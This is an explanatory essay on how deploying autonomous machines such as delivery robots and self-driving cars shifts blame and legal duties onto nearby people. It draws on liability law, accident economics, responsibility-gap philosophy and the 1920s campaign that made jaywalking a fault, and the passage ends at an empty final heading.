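# How deploying autonomous systems can shift blame and legal duties onto the humans nearby

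## What it means for responsibility to move

When a machine takes over a task from people, the customs and laws for deciding who is responsible for an accident become harder to apply. A driver who hits a pedestrian is an obvious person to blame and to sue. If software is driving, the candidates include the company that made the machine, the organisation that uses it (the deployer), an employee whose job is to watch it and step in when it fails (a supervisor), and sometimes the pedestrian. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers have studied how blame and legal duties are divided among these parties, and why they sometimes fall on someone who could have done little to prevent the harm.

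Suppose a delivery robot swerves around a bin on a city pavement and knocks down a woman coming the other way, who breaks her wrist. One company built the robot and wrote its software. A meal-delivery firm bought forty of the robots and chose their streets and speed. The firm's remote supervisor had twelve video feeds on screen and did not press the stop button. The woman was reading a message on her phone. She is a bystander, someone exposed to the machine who neither chose to use it nor controls it, but a lawyer for either company would certainly point out that she was looking at her phone.

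Real cases come close to this. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that Trudy Perez, a parking attendant, has sued the delivery robot company Starship Technologies over an accident in a university garage in 2023, when she was 73. She alleges that a robot crossed in front of her, reversed as she walked behind it and knocked her down, fracturing her spine. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people.

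### Four senses of "responsible"

Calling someone responsible for the broken wrist can mean that they caused it, had a duty to prevent it, must pay for it, or are to blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts these distinctions from a list by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causation is the easiest kind of responsibility to establish, but it settles the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. By this test, the software, the choice of street and the unpressed button were all causes. The phone was too, if the woman would have stepped aside had she been looking. The robot was also a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can bear neither legal nor moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to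 act otherwise.

Duties attach to a role before anything goes wrong, and some roles carry duties that nobody could perform. Porter and colleagues ask whether a duty is clear, suits its context, is within the person's practical abilities and doesn't conflict with their other duties. They call it unrealistic, for example, to expect a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly. A duty to catch every swerve on twelve video feeds seems unrealistic for the same reason.

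Blame concerns past events, and it is fair only if the person had a real choice about causing the harm (control) and could have foreseen it (knowledge). People may blame someone who meets neither condition, so experiments that measure how people assign blame don't show whether the person deserves it.

Payment can be separate from all of these. Under vicarious liability an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, so the delivery firm might have to pay even if the supervisor is blamed. Legislatures can also divide responsibility in detail, as Arizona does for delivery robots. Under the Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator*, the business running the robot counts as its operator, and a customer does not become the operator merely by ordering a delivery. A human agent of the business must be able to monitor or control the robot, and an agent who controls it outside the scope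 of the job personally becomes the operator. The neighbouring provision, in Counsel Stack's *§ 28-1224 — Operation requirements*, requires the robot to yield to pedestrians. But the business is the operator "solely" for judging compliance with traffic laws, so the provision does not by itself decide whether Starship owes Perez compensation.

### The rules on who pays

Courts in common-law countries decide most such claims under negligence, which makes people liable for harm they cause by taking less care than a reasonable person would. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty was meant to cover that kind of harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for the harm even after taking every reasonable precaution.

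Two further rules apply when the victim was careless. Under contributory negligence, the older rule, an injured person who was at all careless recovers nothing. Under comparative fault, the court divides the damages according to each party's share of the fault. If the woman's losses come to $100,000 and a court finds her 20% at fault for reading her phone, she recovers $80,000 under comparative fault and nothing under contributory negligence.

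How much care is reasonable? The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia article on the economics of liability, put the reasoning behind this into a simple model. Let c(x) be the cost of taking care at level x, and d(x) the expected cost of injuries at that level. The best level of care for society minimizes c(x) + d(x). At that level, one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of injuries. An injurer who doesn't have to pay for injuries considers only c(x) and takes no care. Under strict liability, the injurer bears both costs and so has the same reason as society to minimize their sum. Negligence leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly,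 because an injurer who falls short of the standard must pay for the full loss, one who meets it owes nothing, and exceeding it wastes money.

### The cheapest cost avoider

Often either side could have prevented the accident. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that in such cases the loss should fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent that kind of accident at the lowest cost. *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) summarises the larger aim as minimising the sum of the costs of accidents and of avoiding them.

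Suppose a fleet of robots causes $5 million of injuries a year. A redesign costing $2 million a year would prevent 80 per cent of them. Alternatively, a million pedestrians could prevent 50 per cent if each put $3 worth of time and attention a year into taking extra care.

| | Cost of prevention | Injuries prevented | Injuries remaining | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
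| Redesign | $2 million | $4 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Pedestrian care | $3 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |

The redesign would cost $2 million and prevent $4 million in injuries, leaving society $2 million better off. But a company that does not pay for injuries would save nothing by redesigning, so it has no financial reason to do it. Pedestrians will not make up for this by taking more care, because each would spend $3 to reduce $5 of expected injury by only $2.50, leaving society $0.5 million worse off in total. Each would gain by paying $2 towards the redesign, which would save that person $4, but a million strangers cannot negotiate with a robot company. The choice of liability rule therefore matters. Under strict liability, redesigning would cut the company's yearly bill from $5 million to $3 million, including the cost of the redesign. Under negligence,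 a court applying Hand's formula would find the failure to redesign careless, because the $2 million burden is less than the $4 million saving.

If the company, under strict liability, can escape a share of the damages by pointing to the victims' inattention, the redesign saves it only the remaining share of the $4 million. Once it escapes more than half, the redesign saves less than $2 million and no longer pays for itself. The effect on the company is the same whether some victims recover nothing or all of them recover less. Schäfer and Schönenberger make the same point about victims who never sue, arguing that if only half of all victims sue, courts would have to double the damages to restore the incentive.

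Economists reply that in the standard model, plain negligence, contributory negligence and comparative fault all lead both sides to take the right amount of care, as long as courts set the standard of care at the efficient level. Schäfer and Schönenberger also mention empirical work from 1989 that favours contributory negligence as an incentive to avoid accidents. In the example above, an efficient court would never demand the $3 of care, so no pedestrian would lose a claim for omitting it. The problem is therefore a standard set too high for the victim, not the defence itself. But Schäfer and Schönenberger also say that courts find it very difficult to identify the efficient level. A court that overestimates how much care pedestrians can take at low cost will weaken the company's reason to redesign.

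The analysis does not always favour the pedestrian. If glancing took effort worth ten cents a year per pedestrian and prevented the same half of the injuries, pedestrian care would cost $100,000 and gain society $2.4 million, more than the redesign gains. Pedestrians would then be the cheapest cost avoiders, and a duty to glance would be reasonable. A known weakness of a strict rule with no defence is that a victim who expects full compensation has no financial reason to take care, at least in the model.

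Neither negligence nor strict liability makes the injurer pay for the victim's precautions. Schäfer and Schönenberger imagine an activity worth 100 to the injurer, with precautions costing the injurer 40 and the victim 30, and expected accidents costing 50. Society loses 20, but the injurer still gains 60 under negligence and 10 under strict liability. For delivery robots, the victim's precautions are the attention that people on the pavement must now give the machines. That burden grows with the number of people who meet them, and King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that Starship is redeploying its 1,200 robots from campuses to cities.

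Coleman raises a different kind of objection. Even after the redesign, $1 million of injuries remain that are not worth preventing. Under negligence, the victims bear these losses, though they did nothing to deserve them, because efficiency gives no reason for anyone else to pay. Calabresi's answer was to spread such losses through insurance. Coleman, who had once worked within Calabresi's framework, came to think that it starts from the wrong question. Its question is what society should do about accidents in general, while the question in the law of injuries is whether one person wronged another. If Coleman is right, showing that the woman could have avoided the robot at lower cost would not be enough to cancel the companies' duty of care to her.

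### When a shift is justified

The cost of preventing harm is not enough on its own to justify moving responsibility onto someone. A better test compares each party's control over the harm, knowledge of the risk, benefit from the activity and cost of prevention before and after the system is deployed. Control and knowledge matter because blame is unfair without them. Benefit matters because those who gain from a risky activity have a weaker complaint about bearing its losses. Moving responsibility to a party is justified to the extent that the party has gained control, knowledge and benefit, and can now prevent the harm at lower cost.

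Before the robot, a courier carried the meal on foot and could see the woman and stop. The courier's control has passed to the maker, through the software, and to the delivery firm, which chooses the streets and speed. None has passed to the woman. She can predict a robot less well than a person, she gains nothing from a stranger's lunch, and avoiding a collision now takes more of her attention. She therefore should not have a new duty to watch for robots, unless it takes as little effort as a glance. The supervisor has gained a stop button and some view of the street, which supports a duty to stay at the screen but hardly a duty to prevent every fall. Someone who kicks a robot into the road has full control and full knowledge, so it is fair to hold that person responsible for the result.

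The four counts can conflict. For example, a supervisor may have the best chance to stop an accident but the least to gain from the business. The law can respond by separating the senses of responsibility, so that the supervisor keeps the duty to prevent accidents and the employer pays for the harm. Because the test measures only change, it will miss unfairness that existed before the machine was introduced.

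### Gaps and crumple zones

Responsibility shifts when it moves from one party to another, whereas a responsibility gap arises when nobody seems answerable. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines able to learn create such gaps. In this account, an operating manual ordinarily transfers control from maker to user, because it specifies what the device will do and the user accepts responsibility for that by switching it on. If someone burns down a house with a candle, the user is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is. A learning machine breaks this arrangement because it changes its own rules of behaviour while in use. Matthias imagines a robot pet that learns to save its battery by galloping and then runs into a small child. The maker did not program the gallop, and the parents could not have predicted it. Matthias concludes that society must either give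 up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Matthias's conclusion is at least too broad. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but strict liability lets a court order compensation without finding anyone at fault. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) reply that Matthias identified only a gap in culpability. They add three others: people may be unable to explain their decisions to one another, officials may be unable to explain theirs to the public, and designers and users may fail to see or act on their duty to prevent harm. They also point out that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, because so many people contribute to one outcome. In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA,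 the philosopher Trystan Goetze suggests that developers and deployers can take responsibility without being to blame, as a parent apologises and cleans up after a child.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that responsibility gaps do harm because people who can avoid blame have less reason to work for safety, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They add that the frustrated wish to blame somebody may lead people to look for scapegoats, in which case the blame shifts to someone instead of leaving a gap. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. This can happen by accident or by intention. The nearest operator's failure to step in is usually the most visible cause, as Porter and colleagues note, and the operator is often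 also the easiest person to sue.

Responsibility can shift to a person near the machine in several ways. Social norms change what counts as careless, so reading a phone on the pavement becomes a fault once people expect pedestrians to look out for robots. A supervisor has a duty to intervene, even when there is no time to do so. A doctor has a professional duty to answer for a judgement that software helped to form. Under product liability law, which covers harm from defective products, a maker can defend itself by arguing that the user misused the product or was careless. A supplier can use contracts to pass losses to its customers, though contracts rarely bind a bystander who signed nothing. Oversight rules require a person to check an automated system and be able to overrule it, and after a failure that person may have to explain why the check missed the error.

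## How American pedestrians came to be blamed for car crashes

Between about 1910 and 1930, Americans changed their view of who was at fault when a car hit someone in a city street. In *Street Rivals*, the historian Peter Norton (2007) writes that in 1910 most people, including many motorists, would have blamed the driver alone if the car was going faster than a horse-drawn vehicle. By 1930 most agreed that a pedestrian who obstructed cars was a "jaywalker", and that busy streets were for vehicles except at crosswalks. Norton argues that car clubs, dealers and manufacturers set out to bring about this change. It also reached the courts, where an injured bystander could lose an entire jury award as a result.

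### Equal rights in the street

Under the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case, everyone on the highway had equal rights. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes a 1926 Chicago traffic survey that still found nothing in the law to keep a pedestrian off any part of the roadway. Drivers, however, had most of the duty to keep the street safe, because the size and weight of cars could make them "a most serious danger", as New York's highest court observed in 1913. In 1919 the New York magistrate Bruce Cobb held drivers responsible even for the safety of someone who darted diagonally across a crowded street.

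Juries seem to have favored pedestrians more than the law did. Charles W. Price, a safety expert, wrote in a car industry journal in 1923 that juries almost always gave the pedestrian the benefit of the doubt and made the car's owner pay "irrespective of responsibility for the particular accident". If Price was right, juries were applying something close to strict liability in what were formally negligence cases, and some careful drivers must have paid for accidents they could not have prevented.

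Speed limits put the burden of prevention on drivers too. In 1906 the median state speed limit for cities was ten miles per hour. Police could hardly enforce such limits, and deaths rose steeply. According to the University of Virginia (2006), Norton estimates that well over 210,000 Americans died in traffic accidents from 1920 to 1929. About three in four of those killed in cities were pedestrians.

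### The Cincinnati vote

In 1923, more than a tenth of Cincinnati's population, 42,000 people, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring every local car to have a speed governor that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The ordinance would have relied on the car to prevent crashes, and pedestrians would have kept crossing streets as before.

Local car businesses paid for a large "vote no" campaign. KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of ‘jaywalking’* (2026) reports that they formed a General Citizens' Committee for the purpose and campaigned on personal freedom. Voters rejected the ordinance, by seven to one according to the *Cincinnati Enquirer*'s headline.

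According to Norton, the Cincinnati vote did more than any other event to organise "motordom", as the car clubs, dealers and manufacturers called themselves. They had won easily, but had seen how many people were willing to give up the car's main advantage, its speed. Speed governors also had support outside Cincinnati. In a 1926 survey of police chiefs, 318 favoured them and 161 opposed them. For a lasting defence, motordom would need people to believe that cars belonged in the street and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

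### Otto Nobetter and the jaywalker

Fines alone had not persuaded anyone of this. When the police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, many told the officers to stand aside, and some women hit them with parasols. The police relaxed enforcement.

Norton finds the model for a gentler method in factories. States had passed workers' compensation laws, which made employers pay for accidents at work. Industrial safety posters then shifted some of the responsibility back to workers by featuring Otto Nobetter, a fictional factory hand who maimed himself every week through his own stupidity. The parallel with the street is incomplete because injured workers could claim compensation regardless of fault. The posters might prevent some injuries, but they could not release employers from paying for the rest. An injured pedestrian had to sue for negligence, and could lose the claim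 if found to have been careless.

The jaywalker was the street's version of Otto Nobetter. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, and "jaywalker" at first meant someone who did not know how to walk in a city and got in the way of other pedestrians. Motorists and safety campaigners then used the word against anyone who crossed a street in the wrong place. Many people found it offensive, and the *New York Times* called it "a truly shocking name" when New York's police commissioner applied it in 1915 to people crossing mid-block.

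Cities spread the message through safety weeks, which were public campaigns against accidents. These did not begin as propaganda for the car. Some parades carried cars dressed as demons, and posters showed mothers holding limp children. But local car promoters usually supported the campaigns, and the publicity increasingly concerned careless pedestrians. In Syracuse in 1913, a man in a Santa Claus suit shouted at jaywalkers through a megaphone. In 1920, San Francisco's campaigners pulled pedestrians into mock courtrooms and lectured them before a crowd. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards explaining that cutting corners had been acceptable among horses but was now dangerous. At a New York parade in about 1924, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker.

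Not everyone gave in. One Michigan couple crossed "in every place but the crosswalks" and collected about fifteen of the Scouts' cards.

### The accident news service

Most newspapers routinely blamed drivers for crashes. In early 1924, George M. Graham of the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, set out to change this. The Chamber gave newspapers forms on which reporters recorded the details of local accidents. When the papers returned the completed forms, the Chamber itself decided who was to blame, then sent back statistics and safety advice for the papers to print.

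The arrangement let an interested party decide who was at fault, and readers could not see how it decided. A form can accurately record that a man crossed mid-block and a car hit him at 30 miles per hour. But whether he or the driver caused the accident depends on what each was supposed to be doing, which was in dispute. Graham had announced before the first forms came back that the pedestrian was at fault in most accidents.

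By November 1924 Cobb, now magistrate of New York City's Traffic Court, had noticed a fashion for blaming 70 to 90 per cent of accidents on jaywalking, and suspected that much of this was "a smoke screen, to hide motordom's own shortcomings". The Chamber was not the only source of such figures. Since 1923 the Chicago Motor Club had been buying newspaper space to publicise findings that put pedestrians' share of the blame at almost 90 per cent.

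To measure the change, Norton searched five large newspapers, two from New York and one each from Chicago, Los Angeles and Washington. The search found 119 articles containing some form of "jaywalker" in all the years through 1922, and 124 uses of the word in 1924 alone. These figures are not directly comparable, because one article can use the word several times, so the 124 uses may come from many fewer articles. The comparison also omits 1923 and does not adjust for overall growth in traffic reporting. Los Angeles debated a new traffic ordinance in 1924, which gave the Los Angeles paper another reason to print the word. Norton notes that the word was still rare that year, and takes its rise as a sign of growth in a much larger group of articles that blamed pedestrians without using it. A count of those articles would be a better measure, but Norton does not give one.

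### Los Angeles and the national model

By 1923, Los Angeles had "no jaywalking" signs paid for by the Automobile Club of Southern California, but pedestrians largely ignored them. The city's traffic commission then hired Miller McClintock, a 29-year-old doctoral student at Harvard, to draft a new ordinance. Car interests led the commission, which also included the electric railways, and its president was the top regional salesman for the carmaker Studebaker. McClintock told the press that modern traffic could not work under the old common-law rule, which gave walkers and drivers the same rights everywhere in the street. According to KCUR, the city council passed the ordinance over the mayor's veto. It took effect in January 1925.

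Downtown pedestrians now had to stay in the crosswalks and obey signals, or pay a fine. Where there was no signal, they had the right to stop oncoming cars by raising a hand, but the *Los Angeles Times* reported that no pedestrian believed the cars would stop, so nobody used it.

The car club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while it explained the rules, and in the last week before enforcement began, every local radio station broadcast nightly talks on them. After that, the police mostly blew whistles at offenders and let the crowd laugh. Norton points out that this had a legal advantage, since arrests would have brought pedestrians before judges, who might have used the common law to question the ordinance. The club also started a successful campaign for a bond issue to build pedestrian tunnels near schools, which protected children and kept traffic moving.

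The Los Angeles ordinance spread through a federal body, the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety. Norton explains in an interview with Hill (2025), in *Walk*, that the conference based its Model Municipal Traffic Ordinance of 1927–28 on the Los Angeles text but left out the pedestrian's right to stop cars with a raised hand. The US Commerce Department recommended the model, and car clubs and manufacturers promoted it. By late 1930, 23 cities outside California had adopted all or part of it, and New Jersey, New York and Wisconsin had made versions of it state law. Cities enforced it unevenly, and many stopped ticketing pedestrians after a week or two.

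### From a traffic rule to a lost claim

These ordinances could defeat a pedestrian's lawsuit even where the police ignored them. Some courts let the jury weigh a violation as evidence of carelessness, while others treat it as negligence per se, which means that the violation itself counts as negligence and the court does not ask what a reasonable person would have done. If the pedestrian's carelessness helped to cause the injury, the doctrine of contributory negligence then defeats the whole claim.

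The California Supreme Court's *Meincke v. Oakland Garage, Inc* (1938) is a clear example. A car hit Vincent Meincke as he was crossing a street in Oakland in the middle of the block. A city ordinance allowed pedestrians to cross there only at a crosswalk, and the nearest was well over a hundred feet away. The jury found for Meincke, but the court reversed the judgment, holding that any reasonable jury would have had to find that his own negligence was a cause. He had broken an ordinance designed to prevent this kind of injury, was still breaking it when the car hit him, and would not have been hurt if he had obeyed it.

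Meincke's lawyers pointed to testimony that the driver had seen him from 75 or 100 feet away and turned towards him just before the collision. This might have saved the claim under the doctrine of last clear chance, which let a careless victim recover damages if the defendant had negligently missed a final chance to avoid the accident. But nobody had asked the trial judge to explain the doctrine to the jury, so the court would not uphold the verdict on that basis.

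An earlier California Supreme Court decision, *Hopkins v. Galland Mercantile Laundry Co* (1933), shows how little the pedestrian's actual carelessness could matter. A truck reversed into a man crossing Stockton Street in San Francisco opposite an alley. The ordinance allowed crossing only at a crosswalk, which required a meeting of two streets, and it classed any roadway under 20 feet wide as an alley. An engineer measured this one at 19 feet 4 inches. If it had been eight inches wider, the man would apparently have been crossing lawfully. His lawyers argued that a pedestrian would need to carry a yardstick to know where to cross. The court conceded the force of this argument but upheld the ordinance and approved the trial judge's order that the jury find for the defendants. It added that a cautious person would have seen the danger of crossing there. Yet the driver of the reversing truck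 surely had at least as much control over the collision as the man behind it.

Pedestrians could also no longer rely on custom, which had once been their best argument. Loretta Hurtel stepped off a Los Angeles kerb, in a marked pedestrian lane, at the traffic signal's first bell, although an ordinance required her to wait for the second. In *Hurtel v. Albert Cohn, Inc*, Justice Thompson (1936) ruled that the trial judge had been right to exclude evidence that pedestrians in the city habitually started on the first bell, because custom could not excuse breaking the ordinance.

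Courts elsewhere disagreed about how much an illegal crossing should count against a pedestrian. In Nebraska, Judge Carter (1938), in *Doan v. Hoppe*, quoted a ruling that crossing between intersections against an ordinance was negligence as a matter of law. In Wisconsin, Justice Doerfler (1928), in *Ford v. Werth*, held that such a breach was not necessarily contributory negligence. The pedestrian, Ford, had died after crossing Main Street where crossing was forbidden, but he had reached the middle and looked for traffic, and the driver did not notice him until he was about 30 feet away. The court ordered a new trial and left it to a jury to decide whether Ford's breach had caused the accident.

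California's rule changed when Chief Justice Gibson (1942) held in *Pipoly v. Benson* that the Los Angeles crosswalk ordinance was invalid because state law already covered the subject. The California Supreme Court then applied the decision to San Francisco's ordinance, so breaking it was no longer contributory negligence in itself. Meincke had lost his verdict four years earlier under a similar ordinance. The court based the change on a conflict between city and state powers and did not say that the ordinances had treated pedestrians unfairly.

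### Whether the industry caused the change

Norton's evidence that the industry meant to shift responsibility is strong because it comes from the campaigners themselves. In 1920 Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues that bad publicity could bring "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He wanted people to believe that streets were made for vehicles. Graham told other manufacturers that pedestrians must learn that "automobiles have rights".

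There is less evidence that the campaigners wanted to change the outcome of lawsuits. Norton told KCUR that car clubs in Kansas City worried about drivers being held liable whenever they hit someone, and that the Los Angeles ordinance was meant to stop drivers being blamed automatically. The 2007 article quotes the campaigners on custom, bad publicity and regulation, but the closest it comes to liability is Price's complaint about juries. The complaint at least shows that readers of the industry's press knew what a collision with a pedestrian could cost, though Price may have been describing the problem without proposing ordinances to solve it.

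The timing also makes it harder to claim that the campaign of the 1920s produced the change. Minneapolis and Boston had pedestrian rules by 1910 but hardly enforced them. KCUR dates the Kansas City ordinance, with fines of $5 to $50, to 1911 and the first arrest to January 1912, but newspaper reports from the time, collected in the blog history *Jaywalkers, Jayhawkers, Jay-Towns and Jays* (2014), describe the ordinance as new in the spring of 1912. By 1913 Washington, D.C., had declared that its roadbeds were "primarily intended for vehicles" and forbidden crossing except at corners, so the main legal idea was in print ten years before the Cincinnati vote.

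The insult was older too. The same blog found "jay walker" in a 1907 Oklahoma newspaper and "jay driver" in a 1905 Kansas paper. Norton's article presents "jay driver" mainly as a 1920s reply by pedestrians' defenders, but Norton now dates it to 1904, slightly before "jaywalker". So the industry did not invent the word or the rule, but it could supply money and a national organisation to spread them.

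Some other historians put more weight on what the public wanted. As Norton reports, John Rae wrote of Americans' "love affair" with the car, and Scott Bottles concluded in a study of Los Angeles that the public decided to favour the car over mass transit. Norton replies, in the interview with Hill, that Americans welcomed cars but never chose to depend on them. Clay McShane stresses the alliance between car interests and city planners. Peter Baldwin found that pedestrians in Hartford, Connecticut, gave up the streets under pressure from new regulations and safety measures, which is close to Norton's view.

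The Cincinnati vote is evidence of both the industry's influence and existing public opinion. Opponents of speed governors had far more money, but a margin of seven to one is hard to explain by advertising alone, and the vote came before the national news service existed. Norton also concedes that the *Los Angeles Times*'s sympathy for motorists may have reflected its readers' own. Most likely, the industry sped up and organised a change that a growing number of drivers already wanted. It is unknown how far that change would have gone without the campaign.

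None of this measures how the ordinances affected verdicts. That would require comparing verdicts and settlements before and after the ordinances, in cities that adopted them and cities that did not, and Norton's article contains no such comparison. Appeals are a poor substitute because only disputed cases reach them, but they do suggest that juries changed less than the law did. Meincke's jury sided with the pedestrian in the 1930s. In another case before the California Supreme Court, the jury awarded $3,500 for a girl's death although the judge had admitted a crosswalk ordinance in evidence. In the Mississippi Supreme Court's *Snyder et ux. v. Campbell* (1926), a jury had awarded a pedestrian $1,000 despite a similar ordinance. Where judges treated breaking an ordinance as negligence in itself, they could overrule a jury that still thought as juries had in 1910, so the ordinance could decide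 the case without any change in public opinion.

### How much care was reasonable

Some added care by pedestrians made sense whoever campaigned for it. An expert in *Ford v. Werth* testified that a car like the defendant's could stop within 30 feet from 15 miles per hour. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the whole 30 feet was braking, the distance d in feet at a speed of v miles per hour is

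d = 30 × (v/15)²

This gives a braking distance of 83 feet at 25 miles per hour, the limit proposed in Cincinnati, and 120 feet at 30, before adding any time for the driver to react. If someone steps out 60 feet ahead, a driver can stop in time at 15 miles per hour but not at 30. At 30, the only precaution left at that moment is for the pedestrian to look before stepping out, which takes almost no effort. A duty to look therefore passes the test of control, knowledge, benefit and cost.

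But the driver had chosen the speed and gained the time it saved, and that choice was why pedestrians could no longer rely on drivers to stop. A ban on crossing between corners also demanded much more than a glance. For Meincke, it meant a detour of more than a hundred feet at one in the morning. Denying all compensation was harsher still. It was unlikely to deter pedestrians whom the danger of death had not deterred, and every barred claim reduced what drivers had to pay for the harm their speed caused.

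Children were the least able to perform the new duty, because a small child often cannot judge the speed of a car. They were also among the people most at risk. The University of Virginia reports Norton's estimate that about half of the pedestrians killed in the 1920s were under 18. Even so, in 1925 a jury of Detroit schoolchildren tried a twelve-year-old for jaywalking before an audience of 1,300 and sentenced the child to wash blackboards for a week.

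By the time of *Pipoly*, California's state code had a milder rule that generally let pedestrians cross outside a crosswalk if they yielded to cars, though it was stricter between two neighbouring intersections with signals. Drivers had to yield to people in crosswalks and take due care towards pedestrians anywhere on the road. These rules matched each party's duties more closely to what that party could do. But they did not change the older rule on damages, so a pedestrian who misjudged a gap in the traffic could still lose the entire claim.

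## What self-driving vehicles ask of people on the street

Los Angeles changed its street rules in 1925 partly because Miller McClintock had argued that modern traffic could not work if people crossed wherever they liked. In 2018, some promoters of self-driving cars began making a similar argument. Driving software has to predict where each person nearby will go next, and its predictions are generally most accurate for common behaviour, such as crossing at a marked crosswalk with the light. If the software handles unusual behaviour badly, its developer can improve it or ask people to behave more predictably, and asking is much cheaper.

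Such a request has no legal force in itself. But if most people start taking special care around driverless cars, a jury may come to see anyone who doesn't as careless. A legislature can also turn the request into a rule, and someone who breaks that rule may lose a legal claim, as Vincent Meincke did in 1938. In the United States, there has been pressure for a new legal duty on bystanders, but none seems to have appeared so far.

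### Andrew Ng's request

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Some months later, the Los Angeles Times quoted a request to the public from Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund invested in the self-driving company Drive.AI: "Please be lawful and please be considerate." Ng also told The Verge that many developers could handle someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing along a highway would be dangerous however good the software was. He said companies should work with the government to ask people to be lawful instead of building AI to solve "the pogo stick problem".

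The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* that the promise of self-driving cars had been to eliminate traffic deaths, and that Ng now made this depend on retraining everyone else. Brooks wrote that if governments could change behaviour just by asking, they could ask people not to drive drunk and immediately prevent half of American road deaths. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was redefining the goal to make it easier, and that trains already provide transport kept wholly apart from people.

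Ng had used trains for the opposite purpose, pointing out that people learned not to stand on railway tracks. This is a fair argument for pedestrians having some duty of care, because no vehicle can stop for a person who appears within its braking distance. But a track shows people exactly where the danger is, and a train can neither steer nor stop quickly. A robotaxi can do both, and it uses streets that people have to cross.

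A pedestrian could also obey the law and still be hard for a self-driving car to predict. Streetsblog's *Self-Driving Car Makers Prepare to Blame "Jaywalkers"* points out that every intersection is legally a crosswalk, even without the painted lines and signals that help software to recognise one.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, and Uber both told the Los Angeles Times that they aimed to build cars that could cope with the world as it is, without relying on people to change. Drive.AI made its cars easier for pedestrians to predict by painting them bright orange and fitting screens with messages such as "Waiting for you to cross". However, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety officials, suggested that "new public outreach or even enforcement efforts" might be necessary, according to Streetsblog.

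### Millard-Ball's game of chicken

In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball predicted that self-driving cars would give pedestrians more power. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Millard-Ball applied the game to a pedestrian and a car that reach a crossing together.

Suppose that whichever side waits loses ten seconds, and that a collision is as bad for the pedestrian as losing a million seconds and as bad for the car's owner as losing 100,000. These numbers are invented for illustration. Each cell gives the pedestrian's payoff first and the car owner's second.

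| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −10 | −1,000,000, −100,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | −10, −10 | −10, 0 |

Both sides want to go first, but both would rather wait than collide. The game has two stable outcomes: the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes. The pedestrian's choice depends on q, the chance that the car will fail to stop. Crossing costs 1,000,000 × q seconds on average and waiting costs 10, so crossing is better if

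q < 10 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000

If one human driver in a thousand is drunk or distracted and would not stop, a pedestrian who crosses loses the equivalent of 1,000 seconds on average, and so waits even with the right of way. If a driverless car fails to stop once in ten million encounters, the average loss is equivalent to a tenth of a second, and the pedestrian goes. Millard-Ball adds that the car must have enough room to brake. He wrote that the trip would be like "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" for the passenger, in a passage quoted in The Register's *Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians* (2016).

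Cities could accept this and give more streets over to people on foot. Or, Millard-Ball writes, they could keep traffic moving by removing crosswalks, fencing off the pavement and enforcing jaywalking laws more strictly. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a version of the second option in which liability for collisions falls mainly on pedestrians who break the new rules rather than on the cars' manufacturers. Streetsblog also cites a CNN report on the idea of using facial recognition in the cars to identify people who repeatedly block them.

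Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, model a cyclist who meets a driverless car at a crossing. At first the cyclist always rides across and the car always stops. After they add a 15-point fine and give the car priority, the cyclist always yields, but the fine alone does not produce this result. Even with the fine, riding in front of a stopping car is worth 5 points to the cyclist, while yielding to one was originally worth only 3. Michieli and Badia also raised the value of yielding to a stopping car to 15, on the ground that it was now the correct behaviour. They therefore assume that cyclists will value obeying the new rule, which is much of what a city would need to find out.

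### What happened on real streets

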